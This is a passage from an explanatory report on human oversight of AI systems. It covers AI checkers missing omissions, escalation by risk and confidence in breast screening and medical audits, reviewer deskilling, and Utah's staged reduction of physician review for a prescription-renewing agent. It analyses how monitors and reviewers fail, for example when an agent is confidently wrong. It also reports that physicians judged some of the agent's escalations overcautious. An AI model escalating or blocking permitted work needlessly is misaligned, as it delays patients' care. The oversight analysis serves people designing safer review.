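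The two studies' results differ largely because they combine models differently. One uses a majority vote, which discards an error that only one model detects, while Litvak counted an error as caught if any system reported it. Applied to an agent, his method would block an action whenever any checker flags it, so the checkers' false alarms would add up. Three checks that each wrongly block 0.4% of actions would together wrongly block about 1.2% if their false alarms were independent. Litvak's eleven systems produced 3,641 comments on ten papers, many presumably duplicates, and he didn't measure how many were wrong.

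Even pooled, the eleven systems did much worse than they would have if their failures had been independent. In that case, given their individual failure rates, the chance of all eleven missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100. They missed seven, all of them errors Litvak had made by deleting something from the paper, such as the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

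Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied this weakness in AI-written medical notes. They made flawed copies of accurate consultation notes by removing, adding or altering one fact in each. An AI judge then assessed each note against the consultation transcript. They measured how often the judge rated the flawed copy below the accurate one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight versions of the judge, the score was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and 0.50 to 0.63 for missing ones.

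The gap remained when Fox and colleagues switched to a model from another company. Asking a judge eight times and combining its answers raised the score for missing facts by only about 0.04. They think omissions are hard to detect because there is no text for the model to point to.

Coding agents can also do harm by leaving something out, such as a backup before changing a database. A check that reviews actions one at a time has no backup action to review. It could block the database change because no backup came before it, but only if something prompted it to look for one.

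Fox and colleagues improved detection of omissions by having the judge first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this method flagged 36.9% of notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of accurate notes, while the best conventional scoring judge flagged 8.3% and 6.5%, respectively. The improved method still missed most omissions. Stating the limits of a coding task helps for a similar reason, because it gives the checker something definite to compare with the agent's action.

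People may miss different kinds of errors than AI checkers do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught roughly a quarter to a third of errors, whether the draft omitted something or stated something incorrectly. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, a person could catch omissions that several AI checkers all miss, even if they catch fewer errors overall.

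## Breast screening and clinical audits: choosing which cases people review

Even if people catch errors that automated checkers miss, an organisation has to decide which cases to give them. Claude Code's auto mode brings in a person after a set number of blocked actions. Medical systems often use a score instead. With escalation by risk, people concentrate on the cases most likely to involve something serious, such as a cancer, while with escalation by confidence, they review the system's lowest-confidence answers. Reviewers can correct errors only in the cases they see, so both methods depend on the score picking out the right ones.

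### One radiologist or two

The best evidence on escalation by risk comes from breast screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read every woman's scan. The Swedish MASAI trial, described in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI could identify the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

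In the AI group, a commercial system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Only 7.2% of scans scored 10, so about 92% had one reader instead of two. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the scan, as usual.

The AI also helped radiologists look for cancer. It marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists were told to read each scan without the marks first and turn them on at the end, but they could see the risk score from the start. The researchers wanted them to know which scans were more likely to show cancer, so that they would raise fewer false alarms on low-scoring scans and miss fewer cancers on high-scoring ones. This design makes use of the low-prevalence effect.

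Radiologists still often overruled the system. For roughly the top 1% of scans, they were told to call the woman back for tests unless the AI's finding was obviously false, but they called back only 38.9% of these women.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
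| Recalls that found no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The number of readings was 44% lower with AI support, as in an interim analysis of the first 80,000 women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in *The Lancet* in January, reports the final results. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Some are cancers that the radiologists missed.

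Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to show that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard. This is good evidence that removing most second readings, with AI support for the remaining reader, did no large harm, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

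The rise in the share of cancers found at screening, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. However, radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. This suggests that most of the extra cancers would not have come to light within two years. Finding a dangerous cancer early is the purpose of screening, but finding one that would never have caused harm leads to unnecessary treatment. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones, and Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that raises most concern about overtreatment. Both findings are encouraging. But none of the trial's analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis, as Sánchez (2026) notes in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*

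The trial also can't separate the effects of the AI's three functions: choosing the number of readers, showing a risk score and marking suspicious areas. Removing a second reader is unlikely to increase the number of cancers found, so the gain presumably came from the scores and marks. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, used AI differently and found only 4–5% more cancers, compared with 29% more in MASAI. An organisation that copied only the staffing change might save as much work but find fewer cancers than before.

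### Scans that no radiologist reads

At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial didn't test a natural next step, which would be to let the AI clear low-risk scans by itself. Gommers says the trial does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

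Removing the only remaining reader is a different change from going from two readers to one, because a single reader can still notice a cancer on a scan that the AI scored low. Without a reader, that cancer goes undetected until the woman has symptoms or comes to her next screening. To decide whether to keep the remaining reader, a programme would need to know how many cancers single readers find on low-scoring scans and how dangerous those cancers are. It would also have to check that the answer holds locally, since MASAI used one AI system and one make of scanner, in one country, with mostly experienced radiologists.

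Researchers can test an AI system that makes decisions without human review. Sánchez describes a trial in which a system checked 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, and no specialist reviewed its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator. A hospital could weigh those figures against the alternative, which for some patients might be no eye examination.

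### The READY method

Few organisations can run a randomised trial before they deploy an AI agent. In September 2026, researchers at Scale AI proposed a cheaper way to decide how much human review an agent needs, called Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, or READY (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, *READY or Not*, 2026). Scale AI's business includes testing AI systems, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt such formal tests.

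In a medical records audit, an agent receives a patient's record and a question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It finds the relevant evidence, applies the clinical standard and answers "yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous". It also gives a confidence score as a percentage. The hospital then has to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

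READY makes this decision in four steps:

1. The organisation sets a reliability target for the agent and its reviewers together.
2. It runs the agent on cases with known answers, and records whether each answer was right and how confident the agent was.
3. Using half of the cases, it compares possible confidence thresholds. The system would accept answers at or above the threshold and send the rest to a person. The organisation picks the cheapest threshold that meets the target with a margin, which was five percentage points in the audit study.
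4. It applies that threshold, unchanged, to the other half of the cases. The policy passes only if the data support, with 95% confidence, a reliability at or above the target.

The combined reliability is c × a + (1 − c) × h, where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. If a hospital accepts 70% of an agent's answers without review, 84% of those are right, and 90% of the reviewed cases end up right, the combined reliability is 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.9, or about 86%.

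The last step needs fresh cases because the chosen threshold partly reflects luck in the cases used to choose it. When Chatrath and colleagues tested policies over a range of targets, 95% passed on fresh cases with the five-point margin, but only 46% without it. With GLM-5.2, people seemed to need to review only 10.9% of cases. It scored 76.2% on the fresh cases against a target of 76%, but failed because the data were only enough to guarantee 72.5%.

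A pass applies only to the version tested, so an organisation that changes the model, the tools or the kind of case has to test the agent again. READY's basic form also counts all failures as equally bad, although an organisation can add a separate limit on severe ones.

### Why accuracy alone does not settle the amount of review

Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agents on 750 audits. On the cases used to choose the thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. For the agents to pass at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital that chose GPT-5.4 for its slightly higher accuracy would need about a third more human review.

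The main reason is that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence about 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. In the half of its answers with the highest confidence, Sonnet 5 was correct 83.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% for GPT-5.4.

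If cases were picked at random, people would have to review nearly half of either agent's cases to reach 81%, the target plus the margin. Selecting cases by confidence reduced the share they had to review by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5, but by only about 8 for GPT-5.4.

Across the 16 agents, accuracy had almost no correlation with how well an agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Sixteen agents on one task can't establish a general rule, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a more accurate agent needs less review.

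The exact review percentages are less reliable than the general point. A threshold can only fall between confidence levels that the agent uses, so some policies require more review than necessary. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the most informative confidence, but 61.9% of its cases needed review because its nearest workable threshold overshot the reliability target. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also overshot, with estimated reliabilities of about 86% and 83%.

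The results also depend on Chatrath and colleagues' assumption that 90% of the escalated cases would end up right, however difficult they were. No clinician reviewed these cases. If the agent had already answered half of them correctly, reviewers would have to fix four in five of its errors, without spoiling any correct answers, to reach 90%.

That may be optimistic. In the experiment that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors in AI-drafted messages. If clinicians did no better on these audits, and half of the escalated answers were already right, about 63–67% of reviewed cases would be right after review. Sonnet 5's policy needs at least 67.7% to pass, and GPT-5.4's needs 80.5%, so both would fail. Clinicians might do better here, because they would know that the agent was unsure and could work through the record themselves. An organisation should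 measure how accurate clinicians are on these cases before relying on the result.

The target of 76% was also only a few points above what the two agents achieved alone. At a target of 85%, every agent needed people to review more than 90% of its cases. For these agents on this task, escalation saved a useful amount of work only when the hospital could tolerate many errors. A more accurate agent could save more work, provided its confidence was still informative.

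### An example with 10,000 cases

The same reasoning applies to an agent that fails much less often. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. Its operator can review 1,000 cases, and reviewers fix 80% of the errors they see.

| How the operator picks the 1,000 cases | Errors that reviewers see | Errors fixed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a score that picks out most errors | 80 | 64 | 36 |
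| At random | 10 | 8 | 92 |
| By confidence, when the agent is confident in 95 of its errors | 5 | 4 | 96 |

If the operator escalates a share s of an agent's E errors to reviewers, who fix a share f of those, E × (1 − s × f) errors remain. Because s and f multiply, selection matters as much as the reviewers' skill. With 100 errors and both shares at 80%, 36 errors remain, and raising either share to 100% would cut that to 20.

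Good selection can also make reviewers more alert. With a useful score, 8% of the cases they see contain an error, compared with 1% when the operator picks at random. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so reviewers would probably fix a larger share of the errors they see with the score than with random selection. The advantage of good selection may therefore be larger than the table shows.

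### When the system is confidently wrong

If the agent is confident in 95 of its 100 errors, escalating the cases with the lowest confidence does worse than selecting cases at random. Reviewers spend their time on cases where the agent was unsure but mostly right, and even perfect reviewers would leave 95 errors uncorrected. The operator might not notice, because the reviewers would be busy and would still find an occasional error. To find the other errors, someone has to check cases that the system accepted without review, for instance by sampling them at random over time.

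In the READY study, some agents' confidence scores were of little use for choosing which cases people should review. Google's Gemini models assigned 100% confidence to up to 73% of cases, so no threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones within that group. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and the only policy that passed for it was to review every case. READY at least revealed the problem before anyone relied on the agent.

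US hospitals had no such warning about the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Sánchez, hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone evaluated it independently. A later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians could see when an alert was false, but they saw patients one at a time and could not tell how many cases the model was missing.

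When an AI misses a cancer, it can also mislead a person who does review the scan. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 scans with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader's detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The experiment was small and included far more AI errors than normal screening would, but it suggests a risk in MASAI's design: a low AI score could make the single reader less watchful on scans where the AI was wrong. MASAI's AI group still found more cancers overall than the standard group, but detection of a particular kind of cancer could be worse. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, which can be hard to see on a scan, compared with 40 in the standard group, though that difference could easily be chance.

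False alarms can mislead people as well. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated scans alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 scans, so these results are a poor guide to how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. But they suggest that reviewers will correct more errors if they form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

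### Skill loss among endoscopists

Reviewers can judge without the AI only if they keep the skill to do so. The best-known evidence that they may lose that skill comes from colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen as the doctor works.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction with those on AI-free days in the three months after. The same 19 doctors carried out both sets, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

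Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. The drop remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. However, doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so the drop seems to have involved less serious growths.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so other changes at the centres could explain the drop. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the tool arrived to 1,382 afterwards, counting those with AI, so doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that someone with decades of experience could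 lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A habit may be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but patients examined without AI would be worse off in either case.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often a doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

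| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results differed reliably before and after AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth after AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before (95% confidence interval). The best estimate in Poland was 31% lower odds. The Norwegian trial therefore makes a loss that large less likely for doctors like these, but doesn't rule out a smaller one.

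Both results could be correct. The Norwegian measure left out growths under 5 millimetres, so a loss of skill at finding only the smallest adenomas would show up only in the Polish data. The AI also didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it. The two studies make skill loss a reasonable concern, but they don't show how common or lasting it is. Budzyń and colleagues call their own work hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters in the journal.

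They also raise a problem for trials of AI. If using AI makes doctors perform worse without it, a trial in which the same doctors work both ways will make AI look better than it is. MASAI's radiologists rolled dice before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so the trial is open to this bias, although there is no direct evidence that it occurred.

In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who use a reliable tool practise one part of the job less and give more attention to others. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work or simulator practice with the AI turned off. MASAI's rule that radiologists read each scan before turning on the AI's marks might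 also preserve skill with little extra effort, because they practise searching unaided on every scan, but the trial did not test whether it does.

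## Utah's prescription renewals: reducing review in stages

The READY method fixes the amount of human review before an agent starts work. An organisation can instead check everything at first, then check less as the agent builds a track record. Utah is trying this with an AI agent that renews prescriptions. The state's agreement with the company is public, so outsiders can see how much evidence each reduction in review requires.

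### What the agent may do

The agent belongs to Doctronic, a US company that offers an AI health assistant. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend rules for a limited time so that companies can test AI products. State and federal laws don't normally allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the US drug regulator has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

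The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The agent may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the medicine is on a list of about 190 common ones, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and contraceptives. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

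A patient first proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or label. The agent checks the details against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions, in case a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks whether the drug is working and asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. The agent recommends renewal if it looks appropriate, and passes the patient to a physician if the information conflicts or the case looks complicated. These triggers for escalation are mainly clinical, whereas escalation in the hospital audits was based on confidence. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any point.

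### The three phases

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The pilot therefore moves from approval before each action to a full after-the-fact audit, then to an audit of samples. Escalation continues throughout.

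Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each medication group now leaves phase one separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and the Office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the original drug list, phase one will cover at least 2,250 renewals.

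The agreement counted patients, but the Office now counts prescriptions. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. So 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people, and one misunderstanding about a patient's health could affect several prescriptions.

According to the most recent accounts, the pilot is in phase one. Fierce Healthcare reported this about seven months after the signing, and in June 2026 the American College of Physicians still described the current phase as one with physician review. The agreement's 12 months ended in October 2026. The Office says it would have to decide on any continuation, and its *Frequently Asked Questions* announces neither an extension nor a move to phase two.

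Reviewing an action afterwards is less risky for a prescription renewal than for a database deletion, because the patient has usually taken the drug for some time and a physician who spots a mistake the next day can phone the patient or the pharmacy. But a day may be too long for a patient on a blood thinner who has started to bleed, and the agreement sets no deadline for the phase two reviews.

### The first five months

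Utah published results in May 2026. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician then reviewed those cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate.

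| Outcome | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| Agent recommended renewal, first physician agreed | 66 |
| Agent recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| Agent recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | 2 |
| Agent escalated, physician considered this appropriate | 19 |
| Agent escalated, physician considered this overcautious | 9 |

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

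The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the agent had gathered. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office says a pharmacy record may leave out recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy, or a hospital note stopping the drug. If the patient doesn't mention these things, a physician reading the agent's notes has no reason to object. AI judges had the same difficulty with facts missing from medical notes. The 97% is therefore stronger evidence that the agent reasons acceptably from its notes than that each renewal was right for the patient.

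### When reviewers disagree with one another

The second physician saw only the cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could only raise the agent's score. The published percentages allow a rough estimate of the result if two physicians had reviewed every recommendation.

Both physicians objected to 3% of recommendations, and only the first objected to another 6%. If the two had been equally strict and had judged independently of each other's notes, the second alone would also have objected to about 6%. The agent's approval rate would then be about 85% if renewals needed approval from both physicians, 91% if only one physician reviewed them, and 97% if approval from either of the two was enough.

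On these assumptions, the physicians would disagree with each other about 12% of the time. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agree with the agent as often as they agree with one another. This is encouraging because it suggests the agent's recommendations are about as acceptable as a colleague's, but it also means the agreement rate cannot reveal rare failures.

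A renewal counts as a failure if a careful physician who knew all the facts would have refused it. Let p be the share of renewals that are failures, c the share of failures to which reviewers object, and f the share of sound renewals to which they object. The share of all renewals to which reviewers object is then p × c + (1 − p) × f. The table is based on the assumption that reviewers object to every failure and to 9% of sound renewals.

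| True failure rate | Expected objections in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|
| None | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 909 |
| 1 in 100 | 991 |

Chance alone would move each count by about 56 in either direction, too much to distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from a perfect record. Collecting more cases would reduce the effect of chance, but not the effect of differences in how strict reviewers are. If the reviewers were slightly stricter and objected to 10% of sound renewals, they would add 100 objections, more than a failure rate of 1 in 100 would add. To measure a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 this way, the state would have to know how often its reviewers object needlessly to within a tenth of a percentage point.

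Grading objections by severity works better than counting them, because physicians who differ over whether to ask for a blood test may still agree that a renewal was dangerous. Doctronic grades them. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported that no disagreement had been graded above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. These grades cover only renewals that someone objected to. To find failures the first physician missed, a second physician would also have to read a random sample of approved renewals without knowing the first one's verdict.

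The difficulty remains even with a numerical pass mark. Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines in another Utah pilot, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The first mark allows at most four disagreements. If Legion's reviewers objected to 9% of sound renewals, even a flawless agent would receive about 22 objections and fail. Physicians may agree more about Legion's narrower list of drugs. If they don't, the easiest way to pass is for reviewers to object less often, which would make their reviews worse.

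### What a clean record proves

Suppose the reviewers missed no failures and found none in n renewals. If each renewal fails independently with probability p, the chance of n renewals without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with the record is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

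| Renewals without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or 1 in 417 |
| 2,250 | 0.13%, or 1 in 750 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

Even a perfect phase one under the original agreement would have shown little, because an agent that fails once in every 100 renewals has an 8% chance of completing 250 without a failure. After 1,250 clean cases across both review phases, there would have been evidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 417. On that evidence, physicians would have stopped reading at least 90% of renewals.

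Counting cases by medication group prevents a long record with allergy tablets from justifying less review of blood thinners. But each group still moves to the next stage after 250 cases, so the evidence for any one group can rule out only error rates above about 1.2%.

The rule also assumes the best case. For 250 cases, the limit is 1.2% if reviewers notice every failure and find none. If they notice only half of all failures, the limit doubles to 2.4%. Finding a single failure raises it from 1.2% to about 1.9%. The limit also applies only if future patients resemble past ones, and the Office acknowledges that it doesn't know how the people who chose to use the service differ from everyone else.

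In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), the software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that a system that has run for a time t without failing has only about an even chance of running for another t without failing, if little else is known about it. More generally, its chance of surviving a further time s is t ÷ (t + s). By that formula, an agent that has completed 250 renewals without a failure has about a 2% chance of completing the next 10,000 without one.

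Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with much stricter targets, such as aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing one system against that limit would take more than 100,000 years of continuous operation, so they looked for other evidence. A good development process and past success with similar products help, but nobody can say precisely how much. Several teams can write separate versions of a program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as AI checkers do. A mathematical proof can show that software matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody could validate such reliability before a system went into use, and warned against designs whose safety depends on it.

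Prescription renewals don't need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. For an allergy tablet, a rate of 1 in 400 may be acceptable. For riskier drugs, the state can limit the harm from a failure instead of trying to prove that failures are extremely rare. The Office's memo proposes this for several medicines. Before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, the agent would ask about bleeding and planned surgery, and a physician would step in if the patient answered yes to any question. Patients would also have to see a physician after about 90 days, then twice a year, with current laboratory results on file. The Office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and has since done so.

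### What samples can find

In phase three, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 renewals would appear in a 10% sample about once in 100,000 renewals. By then, about ten patients would have received a wrong renewal. In a 5% sample, the failure would appear about once in 200,000 renewals. If the reviewers recognise only half of the failures they see, detecting one would take twice as many renewals in either case.

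Random samples are still useful for finding common faults. If an update caused the agent to fail once in 100 renewals, a 10% sample would include about one failure for every 1,000 renewals. Under the agreement, an AI model also reviews every conversation, pharmacists can question any renewal, and Doctronic must report harm that it becomes aware of. The reporting requirement is a weak point, because a patient who falls ill may go to a hospital that has no reason to contact Doctronic.

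In *The Paradoxes of Almost Totally Safe Transportation Systems* (2001), the French safety researcher René Amalberti examined industries such as commercial aviation, where failures are rarer still and disasters occur less than about once in a million operations. Less safe industries improve by investigating incidents and removing their causes. In very safe industries, accidents usually come from unusual combinations of small faults that were harmless separately. The next accident seldom resembles the last, so incident reports do little to help predict it.

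Organisations often add a rule after every incident. Amalberti argued that this can make a very safe system worse, because the rules accumulate and people lose practice in handling the unexpected. He thought some small errors were worth tolerating, because people learn where the limits are by noticing and correcting them.

Doctronic's agent is far from that level of safety, and its physicians had plenty of disputed cases to learn from. Its phase three reviewers could run short of such cases well before the agent becomes that safe. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer would read an average of 10,000 sampled renewals to find one failure. Near misses, such as renewals that a pharmacist stopped or cases that the agent escalated just in time, would be more informative.

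The company also has a reason to reduce escalations. Its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given that physicians considered many escalations overcautious. That would spare patients unnecessary delays, but it would also change the agent, which would start approving kinds of cases it has no record of approving.

### The licensing board's objections

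On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live, and argued that renewal is a clinical decision, in which a physician reconsiders the dose, looks for side effects and interactions, and checks that the drug still works. Without this review, a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

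The next day, state officials refused to suspend the pilot, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the agent must ask about side effects, interactions and effectiveness in every phase. They invited the board to review the data, and the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

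The reply addresses the risk in phase one but covers little of the risk in the later phases, where the board's clinical objection mainly applies. The American College of Physicians focused on those phases and objected to renewals that no physician reviews at the time.

The Office argues more convincingly in its *Policy Memorandum* that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. A covering clinician may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give some emergency refills without the prescriber's approval. Delay can also do harm, since researchers have associated missed medication with about 125,000 US deaths a year. The Office concedes, however, that a full medical record matters most for long-term conditions. It also has no precise national data on how carefully clinicians review ordinary renewals, so nobody knows whether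 the agent is safer than the usual process. Having physicians review a sample of ordinary renewals in the same way would help to answer that.

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even in phases where that physician may not have seen it, so the name is not evidence of oversight. The agreement protects physicians from professional discipline merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue. The Office also found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice, and proposed removing the clause. Liability affects the amount of checking because a company that pays for missed failures has more reason to look for them.

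### Returning to stricter review

The agreement sets out how review decreases but has no rule for increasing it again. It names benchmarks, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but gives no numbers. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand more reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. The Office can also end the pilot at any time, for any reason, and officials said in their reply to the board that they can modify it too. They can therefore restore full review, but nothing commits them to doing so in particular circumstances.

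Utah has written such a rule for other pilots, in which AI systems diagnose and treat a few conditions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach in these pilots stops autonomous operation and returns the system to 100% physician review. Companies must report these events within 24 hours.

Doctronic's agreement could adopt the same rule. One serious event would not prove that the agent had become less reliable, because an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in any 1,000 renewals. Restoring review for the affected medication group during the investigation would still be sensible, since every copy of the agent may have the same fault.

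For smaller failures, the state needs a numerical trigger for restoring full review. Suppose that it tolerates one failure in 1,000 renewals, physicians review 500 a month, and three failures in a month restore full review. At the tolerated rate, chance alone would trigger full review about once in six years. If the true rate rose to 1 in 100, about 88% of months would have enough failures to trigger it. The example assumes that reviewers recognise every failure, so the state would also need to plant errors to measure how many they catch.

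A substantial change to the model, the drug list or the kind of patient should also bring back stricter review, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the earlier record was built under different conditions. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a product after approval and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original did.

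None of these triggers works unless enough physicians are available to resume the reviews. If 500 reviews a month make up a 10% sample, that implies 5,000 renewals a month. At three minutes each, reviewing all of them would take 250 hours a month instead of 25. Doctronic would have to keep that capacity in reserve, or the state would have to accept that patients would wait longer when full review resumed.

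## Automated cars: drivers who watch and remote staff who assist

Someone supervising an automated car may have only seconds to act, whereas a physician who spots a bad prescription renewal the next day can still phone the patient. Companies have tried two oversight structures for these cars. In one, a person watches the road and takes over if the car makes a mistake (human-on-the-loop). In the other, the car must handle emergencies by itself but escalates uncertain situations to remote staff for guidance. Both structures have failed in practice, the first in a fatal crash in 2018 and the second during a power cut in 2025.

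### The Tempe crash

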